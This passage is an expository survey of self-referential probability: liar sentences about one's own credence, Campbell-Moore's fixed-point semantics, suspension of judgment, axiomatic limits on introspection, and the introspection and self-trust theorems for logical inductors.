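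The accuracy standard behind the argument also has strange consequences in other cases. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two sentences, each equivalent to "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2, or my credence in 0 = 0 is at most 1/2". For an agent who is certain that 0 = 0, both are liar sentences, and the total error is at least 0.5. An agent who lowers the credence in 0 = 0 to 0.5 makes both sentences true and can be certain of them, for a total error of 0.25. If rationality requires minimizing error, counting the effects of credences on which sentences are true, then one should be only half confident that 0 = 0. Most people would sooner reject the standard. Rejecting it does not undermine Caie's observation that the usual arguments for coherence assume a fixed truth value, but it does weaken the case for being incoherent.

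### Why not ban the sentence?

One could exclude liar sentences like π by using a tower of languages, or by treating "the probability that ... is at least 1/2" as a grammatical operator, like "not", which attaches to a sentence and can't be applied to code numbers. But Campbell-Moore points out that some harmless generalizations are also hard to express in such languages, such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some credence strictly between 0 and 1", which quantifies over all of Billy's credences.

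Self-reference can also arise by accident. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith remarks that he isn't confident of anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith wins, his remark applies to itself. This can't be determined from the remark's grammar, because it depends on the election. Saul Kripke made the same point about truth in 1975, and Campbell-Moore extends his theory of truth to probability.

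### Filling in truth values step by step

Her semantics uses possible worlds. Each world specifies the ordinary facts and a probability measure over all the worlds, which represents what the agent would believe there. For example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, the agent gives that world probability 1. In either of the other two, the agent gives the blue world and the red world probability 1/2 each.

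We now mark sentences true or false at each world, in stages, starting with no marks at all.

1. Ordinary facts come first. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the other two.
2. The weights then settle "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2", which is true in the blue and red worlds.
3. At the next stage, "the agent is certain that this probability is 1/2" becomes true in those two worlds.

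The language also has a truth predicate, and "φ is true" gets a mark only once φ has one. A disjunction is true as soon as one side is, and false once both sides are. If neither φ nor ¬φ has a mark, "φ or ¬φ" has none either. (This is Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic.)

A sentence may be marked true or false in only some of the worlds. Suppose the agent gives three worlds equal weight, and ψ is true in the first, false in the second and unmarked in the third. The probability of ψ is then somewhere from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on the third world. "The probability of ψ is at least 0.3" is already true and "at least 0.7" is already false, but "at least 0.5" is undecided until ψ is marked in the third world.

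Later stages only add marks, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another stage changes nothing, though reaching it may take infinitely many stages. Unlike the 2013 proof, this one needs no theorem about convex sets, because sentences can remain undetermined.

π does remain undetermined if the agent is introspective, in the sense of giving weight 1 to worlds with the same measure as the actual one. If π were true at such an agent's world, then the probability of π would be below 1/2 there. The same would hold in all the worlds with that measure, so π would be true in them and have probability 1. If π were false, the same reasoning would give it probability 0, which would make it true. So π never gets a mark, and its probability is the whole range from 0 to 1.

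### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore wants the final language to obey classical logic, so her last step is to count as false any unmarked statement that a sentence is true or has at least a certain probability. "The probability of π is at least 1/2" is unmarked, so it counts as false and its negation counts as true. That negation is equivalent to π, so π holds in the final model, but the truth predicate does not apply to it.

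Introspection in its original form fails here. The probability of π is not at least 1/2, but the agent isn't certain of this. Campbell-Moore restates the principle with the truth predicate:

- if "the probability of φ is at least a" is true, the agent is certain of it;
- if "the probability of φ is not at least a" is true, the agent is certain of it.

If the agent is introspective in the sense above, both principles hold for every sentence and every rational a, with closed bounds and no margin of error. The conditions are never met for π, because neither statement falls under the truth predicate. The first principle would hold at these fixed points even without the truth predicate, and only the second needs repair.

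She gives a reason for this restriction apart from blocking the paradox, drawing on a proposal by Johannes Stern about necessity. Introspection moves from a claim to a claim about that claim's quotation, and on Stern's view, such moves should be made using the truth predicate. The restriction also doesn't affect ordinary sentences, since anything that the stages settle from ordinary facts gets a definite truth value, and usually a definite probability.

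Campbell-Moore therefore replies to Caie that introspection, properly stated, is compatible with probabilism. But this is not quite the probabilism he was discussing. The lower end of the range for "π or not π" is 0, and the upper end for "π and not π" is 1. She shows that the two ends are probabilities relative to non-classical logics, but neither meets the three conditions for coherence given at the start. An agent with these beliefs is not certain of every classical logical truth and has no single fair price for a ticket on π.

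In exchange, the construction avoids a weakness of the 2013 assignments. Let G₁ be the liar with p = 1. An assignment P that satisfies the schema gives probability 1 to the claim that P('G₁') is less than 1. The shortfall must then be at least 1/n for some whole number n, yet P gives probability 0 to this bound for each particular n, and so also for any finite list of candidates. This violates Gaifman's condition, which ties the probability of a general sentence to those of its instances. Campbell-Moore proves that her ranges satisfy the corresponding condition if the measures over worlds are countably additive, meaning that weights add up even over an infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets.

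### Suspending judgment

Bowen argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about π. Every precise credence in π gives the agent a reason to change it, and the agent can see this in advance. Suspending judgment is a familiar idea when people either believe, disbelieve or do neither, but it is less clear what it means for someone with degrees of belief. A credence of 0.5 would not work, because it is a precise opinion (the one appropriate to a fair coin) and it makes π false.

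Bowen represents suspension by an imprecise credence, which is a set of credence functions. Suppose some functions in the set give π a value of 0.3 and others give it 0.7. The first group ranks π as less likely than heads on a fair coin and the second ranks it as more likely, so the agent has no view on that comparison. Bowen holds that the agent definitely lacks a view and that suspension is therefore a definite attitude. On a rival reading, the agent has some precise credence, and so a view, but it is vague which.

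This weakens probabilism less than Caie's proposal does. If each function in the set is coherent, all of them give "π or not π" the value 1, so the agent can be certain of it, whereas Campbell-Moore's agent cannot. But the suspending agent has trouble describing its own state. If no single number is its credence in π, then π seems to be true, since π is the claim that its credence in π is not at least 1/2. One can answer that a claim about "my credence in π" is neither true nor false of such an agent, but then the problem returns with a sentence about the whole set.

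For example, let ρ be equivalent to "not every function in my set gives ρ at least 1/2". If the agent suspends judgment and the functions disagree about ρ as they did about π, ρ is true, and the agent seems to have reason to be confident in it. But if every function gives ρ a high value, ρ is false. Bowen accepts that such "revenge" problems arise and proposes that the agent's attitude to these sentences be indeterminate, so that it is vague which set of functions the agent has. A set of such sets represents this vagueness. Another sentence can then refer to the indeterminacy, and Bowen responds by adding another level. Each level handles the sentence it was added for, but the series of levels never ends, much like Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

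### Introspection as an axiom

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, approach the question from the other side. They fix a minimal set of axioms for probability, with classical logic throughout, and ask which principles of self-knowledge one can add. (This is the published version of the 2022 paper mentioned earlier.) Their basic system, RKf, contains a theory of the rational numbers with Peano arithmetic, and allows induction for formulas that contain the symbol P. Its other principles are as follows:

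1. P is a function whose values lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each φ without the symbol P, P('φ') = 1 if and only if φ.
3. P('¬φ') = 1 − P('φ').
4. P('φ∨ψ') = P('φ') + P('ψ') − P('φ∧ψ'), where ∨ means "or".
5. Neither φ nor ψ is more probable than φ∨ψ.
6. From a proof of φ in the system, one may infer P('φ') = 1.

The second principle is stronger than coherence, which allows P to assign the consistency of arithmetic a probability of 0.5. The sixth is a rule of proof, not an axiom. The six principles imply that if P('φ→ψ') = 1, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.

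Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the system becomes inconsistent if we add the iteration axiom: if P('φ') = 1, then P('P('φ') = 1') = 1. Their proof is the one given earlier, with a sentence λ equivalent to "P('λ') is not 1". It uses the sixth principle twice, first to give probability 1 to "if P('λ') = 1, then ¬λ", and then to give probability 1 to λ once the system has proved it.

The iteration axiom requires certainty of an exact, closed condition, P('φ') = 1, which the 2013 schema never guarantees. Since no probability exceeds 1, λ is the liar G₁, and every assignment that satisfies the schema violates the axiom for G₁.

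Using open conditions doesn't make introspection safe as an axiom, however. Cieśliński and colleagues also show that RKf becomes inconsistent if we add "if P('φ') < 1, then P('P('φ') < 1') = 1", although every instance of this is true of an assignment that satisfies the schema. For λ, the new axiom and the rule together imply that if P('λ') < 1, then P('λ') = 1. So the system proves P('λ') = 1, and therefore ¬λ. The rule then gives ¬λ probability 1 and λ probability 0, which contradicts P('λ') = 1. Like inner reflection, this principle can hold of P but still cause trouble when added to the theory.

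RKf gives probability 1 to each sentence it proves, but no consistent extension of RKf can prove that it follows this rule, that is, prove "if φ is provable in this system, then P('φ') = 1" for every φ. Suppose one did, and let χ be equivalent to the negation of this conditional for χ itself. The system proves the conditional, so it proves ¬χ, and the rule then lets it prove that χ has probability 0. From this and the conditional, it proves that χ is unprovable. A system that proves some sentence unprovable also proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

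Cieśliński and colleagues conclude that introspection is not part of the minimal theory of rational probability. They note that this agrees with Timothy Williamson's view, reached on other grounds, that people are not always in a position to know their own mental states. Exact self-knowledge does look like the smallest loss among the things one could give up. The 2013 result shows that the error in P's beliefs about any one of its values can be smaller than every positive number. By contrast, Caie's agent must be half confident of a sentence it knows to be false, and the probability of π could be anything for Campbell-Moore's agent. The argument is weaker for someone who cares about general statements, because P's tiny errors are enough to violate Gaifman's condition.

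Cieśliński and colleagues also study a second system, RKσ, which adds a form of that condition as an axiom. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent. It proves that some whole number has a certain property, yet it also proves of each particular number that it lacks that property. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. RKf does not have this defect. It has an interpretation over the ordinary whole numbers, and the only mathematical sentences it proves are those its underlying theory already proves.

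RKf can include the converse of the iteration axiom, but not the axiom itself. The converse says that if P('P('φ') = 1') = 1, then P('φ') = 1. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the addition is consistent by giving an interpretation in which every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. The 2013 schema implies a stronger version when viewed from outside the system: if the closed condition P('φ') = 1 has positive probability, then it is true.

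## How a logical inductor learns its present probabilities

No program can compute an assignment that satisfies the 2013 schema over arithmetic, and such an assignment never changes. An actual reasoner has to compute its probabilities and revise them as it proves more. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program, called a logical inductor, that does both. Its beliefs about its own probabilities are only approximately accurate at any given time, but the errors shrink towards zero.

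### Prices that run ahead of proofs

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the program produces a function Pₙ that gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. We can read Pₙ(φ) as a probability or as the price of a share that pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The sequence P₁, P₂, ... is called a market. The prices on a given day need not be coherent. For example, a share of φ may cost 0.5 while a share of ¬¬φ costs 0.6.

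A deductive process runs alongside the market and lists more and more proved sentences. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has listed by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, though some may take a very long time.

A program produces the prices, so arithmetic can express a claim about them, such as Pₙ('φ') > 0.7, without a new symbol. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with logics of knowledge that use explicit operators for belief.

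T can prove the value of any particular price by carrying out the computation, but the proof may come late. A proof that P₁₀₀₀('φ') > 0.7 may amount to running the whole market up to day 1000, and the deductive process may not reach it until day 1,000,000. Self-knowledge on day 1000 requires the market to price this sentence correctly that day.

### Traders with continuous orders

The standard for good prices comes from betting. Ramsey and de Finetti required that no bettor have a sure gain, but this is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because anyone who has proved a theorem the reasoner has not yet proved could make a sure gain. Yuan describes the new criterion as a weaker version, in which no efficiently computable bettor can win arbitrarily large amounts without risking arbitrarily large losses.

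A trader is a rule that supplies a formula for each day's orders. The formula gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, based on the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means selling. The formula may combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x). These operations are all continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order.

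For example, a trader can buy P₅(¬¬φ) − P₅(φ) shares of φ on day 5 and sell the same number of shares of ¬¬φ. If φ is priced at 0.5 and ¬¬φ at 0.6, the trader buys 0.1 shares of φ and sells 0.1 shares of ¬¬φ, gaining 0.01 whether φ is true or false.

A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the trader's formula for day n in time polynomial in n. The program does not have to evaluate the formula, so the trades can depend on prices that the program would not have time to compute.

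### Exploiting a market

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and on day n many sentences are still undecided. So we value its cash and shares in every world that is possible on day n, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Such a world may contain arithmetical errors that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its values, over all days and all worlds possible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

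Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day t, the trader risks at most 0.5t before then. From day t on, every share is worth 1 in every possible world, so the trader gains 0.5 on each share and its total gain grows without limit.

A trader can exploit the prices of sentences that T does not prove. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 0.2 and 10 shares of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", in every possible world at least one set of shares pays 10, so the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat the purchase every day.

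A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This condition is called the logical induction criterion. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The limits form a coherent probability assignment, P∞.

Another consequence is that the market can assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ..., then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1, however long the proofs are. This alone does not give the market self-knowledge, because some of the sentences Pₙ('φₙ') > 0.7 may be true and others false, and a trader may not have time to compute which. But the trader can make its order depend on the price of φₙ, which forces the market to learn about its own prices.

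### How the algorithm sets prices

The construction of a market that can withstand every efficiently computable trader starts with a single trader. The trader's formula for day n mentions finitely many sentences, so the possible prices of those sentences form a finite-dimensional cube. A map on this cube adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. The map then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

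This map is continuous because the orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself has a fixed point, a point that the map leaves where it is. At that point the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. For instance, if a trader buys 10 × (0.62 − x) shares at price x, the fixed point is x = 0.62, where it buys nothing.

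The fixed point may have irrational coordinates, so the program looks for rational prices near it. It tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ in every world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than 1.

The full algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into one:

1. List the traders. The program goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program only for as long as its polynomial allows. The kth trader joins on day k.
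2. Give each trader every possible budget b = 1, 2, 3, .... The program scales down a trader's orders where necessary, so that it can't lose more than b in any possible world. A budget has no effect on a trader whose losses never reach it.
3. Add up the orders, with a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ for trader k with budget b.
4. Choose prices at which this combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ.

Suppose trader k exploited the market without its losses ever reaching b. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction, 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, of its unlimited gains. The other budgeted traders could together cost it at most 2, the sum of each budget times its weight, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. But step 4 keeps those gains below 1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Without the budgets, this argument would fail, because one trader's losses could cancel another's gains.

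Each day's fixed point involves only finitely many sentences, so this proof comes with a procedure, unlike the 2013 proof using Kakutani's theorem. The procedure is extremely slow. According to a comment under Yuan's introduction, even the combined trader is computable but not efficiently computable.

### The introspection theorem

The theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... that a program can write out in polynomial time. It also involves lower bounds aₙ and upper bounds bₙ, which may be fixed numbers or may depend on the prices through the kind of continuous formula that traders use. Finally, choose positive rational margins δₙ that converge to 0 and that a program can compute in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are then positive errors εₙ, also converging to 0, such that for every n:

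1. if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
2. if Pₙ(φₙ) is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ) < εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.7, and δₙ is 0.001 on some late day. If the price of φₙ is 0.62, the market assigns probability close to 1 to the statement that the price lies between the bounds. If the price is 0.75, it assigns that statement probability close to 0. If the price is 0.6004, which is within δₙ of the lower bound, the theorem does not constrain the probability of that statement on that day.

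We can make this self-knowledge more precise by using overlapping intervals, such as 0.60 to 0.62, 0.61 to 0.63, and so on. Any price that is not close to 0 or 1 lies at least 0.005 inside one of them. Once δₙ is below 0.005, the theorem applies to that interval, so the market comes to assign a probability near 1 to its price lying in a range only 0.02 wide. The same argument works for narrower intervals.

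If the bound bₙ is the price of another sentence ψₙ, the theorem covers comparisons such as "φₙ is less probable than ψₙ". When the two prices differ by more than δₙ and φₙ's price is not too close to 0, the market learns which is higher.

Expected values need no margin. On day n, the market's expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for the n statements that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the market's expectation of its own price for φₙ approaches that price as n grows. The market may misprice statements whose threshold is close to the actual price, but these make up a shrinking share of the average.

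### Compared with the 2013 schema

| | Reflection schema | Introspection theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Any single sentence φ | A sequence φ₁, φ₂, ... that a program can write out in polynomial time |
| Bounds | Fixed rational numbers a and b | aₙ and bₙ, which may vary with the prices |
| Premise | P(φ) lies strictly between a and b | Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ and bₙ, more than δₙ from both |
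| Probability of the statement if the premise holds | Exactly 1 | Above 1 − εₙ |
| Probability of the statement if it is false | 0, if P(φ) is outside [a, b] | Below εₙ, if Pₙ(φₙ) is at least δₙ outside |
| Where there is no guarantee | At a and b | Within δₙ of aₙ or bₙ |
| Existence | A fixed-point proof without a procedure | A program computes every price |

The theorem needs a sequence because the criterion does not constrain the prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so one could set the first million days' prices at random. On day 5, the market's estimate of P₅(φ) might then be quite wrong for a particular φ, whereas the schema rules out such an error for every sentence.

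The margin δₙ serves the same purpose as the open intervals. In both cases, the guarantee applies only to statements that remain true under small changes in the value. The 2013 assignment has access to its own values to within any positive margin, so the guarantee may fail only at the boundary points themselves. On any given day, the market's traders can distinguish prices only with limited precision, so the guarantee may also fail in a small region around each boundary.

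The rule about small probabilities also has a counterpart for logical inductors. Under the schema, if P gives a closed condition on P(φ) a probability of one in a million, the condition is true. The inductor's εₙ eventually falls below one in a million and stays there. From then on, whenever the market gives a probability of at least one in a million to the statement that the sentence's price is between aₙ and bₙ, the price is in that range or within δₙ of it.

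### A new liar sentence every day

For a rational number p strictly between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence χₙ for each day n, which T proves equivalent to Pₙ('χₙ') < p. The paradox-resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p.

"Logical Induction" compares this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that at 10 o'clock tomorrow your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. Being nearly certain of the claim at that time would make it false, and doubting it would make it true. If your confidence is very close to 80%, it is hard to predict whether the scanner will show a value below 80%.

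Let p = 0.8. If the price of χₙ on day n is 0.7, the sentence is true, so a buyer pays 0.7 for a share that pays 1 and gains 0.3. If the price is 0.9, the sentence is false, so a seller receives 0.9 for a share that pays nothing. The potential profit does not shrink to zero as the price approaches 0.8. At a price of 0.7999 a buyer still gains 0.2001, and at exactly 0.8 a seller gains 0.8.

A trader whose orders could jump would therefore buy one share at any price below 0.8 and sell one at any price from 0.8 upward. It would gain more than 0.2 at every price, so no market could meet the criterion if such traders were allowed. Closed intervals caused the same difficulty in 2013, when a jump in the map removed the fixed point.

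A continuous order must pass through zero to change from buying to selling. Suppose a trader buys one share at 0.79 or below and sells one at 0.81 or above, and its order changes linearly between these prices. At 0.795 the trader buys half a share and gains about 0.10. At 0.8 it places no order and gains nothing, so the market can choose that price. The trader could switch more abruptly, say between 0.79999 and 0.80001, but its order would still be zero at 0.8.

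But the price can't stay at 0.8, because then every χₙ would be false, and a trader could gain 0.8 a day by selling one share at any price near 0.8. This strategy can be continuous because it doesn't need to distinguish prices just below 0.8 from those just above. If the price were always slightly below 0.8, a trader could gain about 0.2 a day by buying one share each day.

Neither strategy makes a profit on average if the price is about 0.8 and the day's sentence is true on 80% of days. A trader who buys one share every day gains about 0.2 on days when the sentence is true and loses about 0.8 on the others, for an average of about 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, ..., χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often, but not that it converges to 0.8.

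For p = 0.8, an assignment that satisfies the 2013 schema gives probability 0.8 to the statement that its value for the liar is infinitesimally below 0.8. In a logical inductor, the price of χₙ on day n falls below 0.8 on particular days, and by ordinary amounts rather than infinitesimal ones. The market's uncertainty about each χₙ is also temporary. If P₁₀₀₀(χ₁₀₀₀) is 0.79999, then χ₁₀₀₀ is true, T can prove it by computing that price, and the price of χ₁₀₀₀ on later days converges to 1.

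### The trader behind the theorems

We can prove the paradox-resistance theorem by building a trader that would exploit any market that violated it. The construction adapts one that Garrabrant and colleagues use for sequences whose truth values look random, such as claims about very distant digits of π. Let p = 0.8, and suppose the price of χₙ on day n falls below 0.79 infinitely often.

1. Each day, the trader has an allowance of at most one share. It buys its full allowance of χₙ if the price is 0.79 or less, nothing if the price is 0.8 or more, and a proportionate amount in between.
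2. The trader only buys at prices below 0.8, so every sentence it buys is true. T can prove each one by computing the day's price, so the deductive process eventually confirms it. Each share then pays 1 and yields a gain of more than 0.2.
3. Until that confirmation, the sentence is false in some possible worlds. If the trader bought a full share on each of a thousand days before the first confirmation, it could be nearly 800 behind in one of them. To limit this risk, its allowance is one share minus the shares still awaiting confirmation. Checking for confirmation may be slow, so the trader spends only a limited time on it each day and counts a share as unconfirmed until a check succeeds.
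4. The trader nevertheless buys an unlimited number of shares in total. Otherwise, there would be a day after which it bought less than half a share altogether. Once the checks had confirmed all its earlier purchases, its allowance would stay above half a share. The next time the price fell below 0.79, it would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction.

In every possible world, the trader's net loss never exceeds 1, while its gains grow without limit. It therefore exploits the market, so the price of χₙ in a logical inductor can fall below 0.79 on only finitely many days. A similar trader that sells shares shows that the price can exceed 0.81 on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any bounds closer to 0.8, so the price converges to 0.8.

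The construction proves a stronger result than the theorem states. The trader's gain per share stays above 0.2 however narrow the range of prices over which its order changes, so the range can shrink every day. Its width on day n can be 1/2ⁿ, for example, because a program can write that number down quickly. The price of χₙ is therefore within 1/2ⁿ of 0.8 from some day on. Any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins works, but a trader cannot reduce the width to zero.

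A variant proves the introspection theorem. Let ψₙ be the sentence aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ. The trader's order for ψₙ is now the product of its allowance and two factors:

- The first factor is 0 if the price of φₙ is outside the interval or on its boundary, and rises to 1 as the price moves δₙ inside.
- The second is 0 if the price of ψₙ is at least 0.99, and rises to 1 as it falls to 0.98.

The first factor ensures that the trader buys ψₙ only when it is true, and the second that it gains more than 0.01 per share. The trader would exploit the market if, on infinitely many days, the price of φₙ were at least δₙ inside the interval and the price of ψₙ were below 0.98. The same argument works if we replace 0.98 with any number below 1, and 0.99 with a number between that and 1. So on days when the premise of part 1 holds, the price of ψₙ must approach 1, and the error εₙ measures how far below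 1 it is. We can prove part 2 with a trader that sells ψₙ when it is false. The margin δₙ allows the trader's order to rise continuously from zero to its full size.

### No date for accuracy

Both theorems describe what happens in the long run. For any sequence of statements about its own prices, a logical inductor is eventually accurate to within 0.01 whenever the price is outside the margin, but the theorem does not show whether this takes a hundred days or 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone who has computed a day's prices can check that day's error, but cannot tell from the theorem how large the error could be on a given later day. The bound of 1/2ⁿ for the liar has the same limitation, because the argument does not identify the day from which the bound holds.

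No such bound is computable for theorems in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any ε > 0 and output a day after which, if T proves φ, the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether T proves φ by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day, later than the program's output for ε = 1/b, on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

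If T proves φ, only the first search can succeed. If T does not prove φ, only the second can, because Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence always converges to a number below 1. Together, the two searches would decide provability, which no program can do for theories of this kind. So no single computable bound works for all theorems, but better bounds may exist for particular sequences, including sequences of statements about the market's own prices.

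The running time is also unspecified. It depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity, not speed. A market that spends longer computing each day's prices might need fewer days to become accurate, but they leave the exact trade-off as an open problem.

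## Trust in later probabilities

Knowing a probability is different from deferring to it, which means adjusting one's own probability to match. A patient may know that her doctor gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and still not believe the diagnosis, because she has no confidence in the doctor. Similarly, a logical inductor that accurately prices statements about its current prices has introspection, but this alone does not show that it defers to the prices it will set later.

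### Van Fraassen's principle

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that rational people defer to their own later credences. Let P₀ be a person's credences now and P₁ her credences at some later time. His principle, known as Reflection, is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r,

where the bar means "given that". Despite the name, it differs from the 2013 reflection schema. The schema starts from the value of P(φ) and constrains what P believes about that value. Van Fraassen's principle starts from a supposition about a value and constrains what the person believes about A on that supposition.

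Her credence in A therefore equals the average of the later credences she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks her credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, her credence today should be 0.6. When the later credence could be any real number, each exact value may have probability 0, and the probability of A conditional on that value is then undefined. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, recommends a version by Brian Skyrms for such cases: given that the later credence lies in some interval, the present credence lies in that interval too.

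Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument, which Briggs sets out in detail in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). Suppose you think there is a 0.5 chance that your credence in A will be 0.9 tomorrow, but your current credence in A, given that tomorrow's will be 0.9, is only 0.6.

1. Today a bookmaker buys a ticket on A from you for 0.60. You agree to cancel the sale if your credence tomorrow isn't 0.9.
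2. If it is 0.9, the bookmaker sells you a ticket on A for 0.90. The two tickets cancel out, and you have lost 0.30.
3. You also make a bet today at even odds. The bookmaker pays you 0.15 if your credence tomorrow is 0.9, and you pay the bookmaker 0.15 if it is not.

You lose 0.15 in both cases, although each bet looked fair to you when you made it.

A weaker kind of deference uses a threshold instead of an exact value. If Q is the trusted assignment, the requirement is

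P(φ | Q(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, calls this "Naive Trust". Applying it to ¬φ shows that the probability of φ is at most t, given that Q(φ) is at most t.

### Self-knowledge without deference

An assignment P that satisfies the 2013 schema can fail to defer even to itself. The proof here is a derivation from the schema, not a result taken from the 2013 discussions. Let G be the 30% sentence, equivalent to P('G') < 0.3. P gives probability 0.7 to P('G') ≥ 0.3, which is equivalent to ¬G. Therefore

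P(G | P('G') ≥ 0.3) = P(G∧¬G)/0.7 = 0.

The threshold rule requires at least 0.3. Given the opposite supposition, that P('G') is below 0.3, G has probability 1.

Failures of this kind occur only when the threshold t is exactly P(φ). If t is lower, P assigns probability 1 to P('φ') being above t, so the supposition doesn't change the probability of φ, which is more than t. If t is higher, P assigns the supposition probability 0, and the conditional probability is undefined.

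Away from the boundary, then, P meets the threshold rule, but only because the supposition adds no information. Deference matters more when the trusted probabilities are still unknown, as a reasoner's own future probabilities usually are. This case doesn't arise for P, which never changes, but it does for a logical inductor, which sets new prices every day.

### No expected change

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices on day n with those on a later day, f(n). They require f to be a deferral function, which means that f(n) is always greater than n and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ qualify. Because the time limit depends on f(n) and not on n, the later day can be very far ahead. Below, m stands for f(n), and Eₙ for the market's expected values on day n.

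Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be a sequence of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time. The theorem of no expected net update states that the difference between

Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(Pₘ('φₙ'))

converges to 0 as n grows. Today's price is thus close to the price that the market expects on day m. Suppose φₙ is about a distant digit of π, and the market expects the price on day m to be near 1 with probability 0.1 and near 0 otherwise. Then its price today should be about 0.1. A more general theorem, on expected future expectations, replaces φₙ with any quantity Xₙ that T proves to have a single value between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long computation.

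The proof combines introspection with a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call preemptive learning. By introspection, the market's price for φₙ on day m is close to its expectation of that same price. So on day m, the expected difference between φₙ (counted as 1 if true and 0 if false) and its day-m price is about 0. By preemptive learning, if the price of φₙ reaches at least p on day n or later, for every large n, then it is already at least p on day n, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The same holds for upper bounds and for expected differences. Since the expected difference is about 0 on day m, it must also be about 0 on day n.

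Agreement on average is weaker than deference. One of Dorst's examples, which goes back to Timothy Williamson and Adam Elga, shows how much they can differ. A clock has one hand and no numerals, and its owner sets the hand at random to one of the twelve hours. You will glimpse the clock and see the hand's position only to within one hour. If the hand is at 2, you will give positions 1, 2 and 3 a credence of 1/3 each.

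Let A be the claim that the hand is at an odd number. Your credence in A is 1/2 before the glimpse. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so your later credence in A will be 1/3. If it is at an even number, your later credence will be 2/3. These average to 1/2, so your expected later credence equals your current one. But if your later credence in A is 2/3, A is certainly false. If you had to bet after the glimpse on whichever of odd or even you then thought more likely, you would always choose wrongly.

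Dorst considers this description of the case paradoxical and does not endorse it. The description holds only if you can't tell what your own credences are after the glimpse. If you noticed that you were dividing your credence among 1, 2 and 3, you could infer that the hand was at 2. A logical inductor's introspection prevents such a pattern from persisting, because on day m the market's beliefs about that day's prices are nearly accurate and it can use them.

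### The self-trust theorem

To get deference, Garrabrant and colleagues extend the agreement on average to cases selected by the later prices. They multiply both quantities by a weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m. The difference between

Eₙ(Xₙ · w) and Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · w)

then also converges to 0. A suitable w can pick out the cases in which the later price of φₙ is high, just as the supposition does in the threshold rule. For a threshold p and a margin δ > 0, they define the weight of a price x as follows:

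- 0 if x is at most p;
- (x − p)/δ if x is above p by at most δ;
- 1 if x is above p by more than δ.

This is the continuous threshold indicator. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a price of 0.953 has a weight of 0.3. A price of 0.95 or below never gets any weight.

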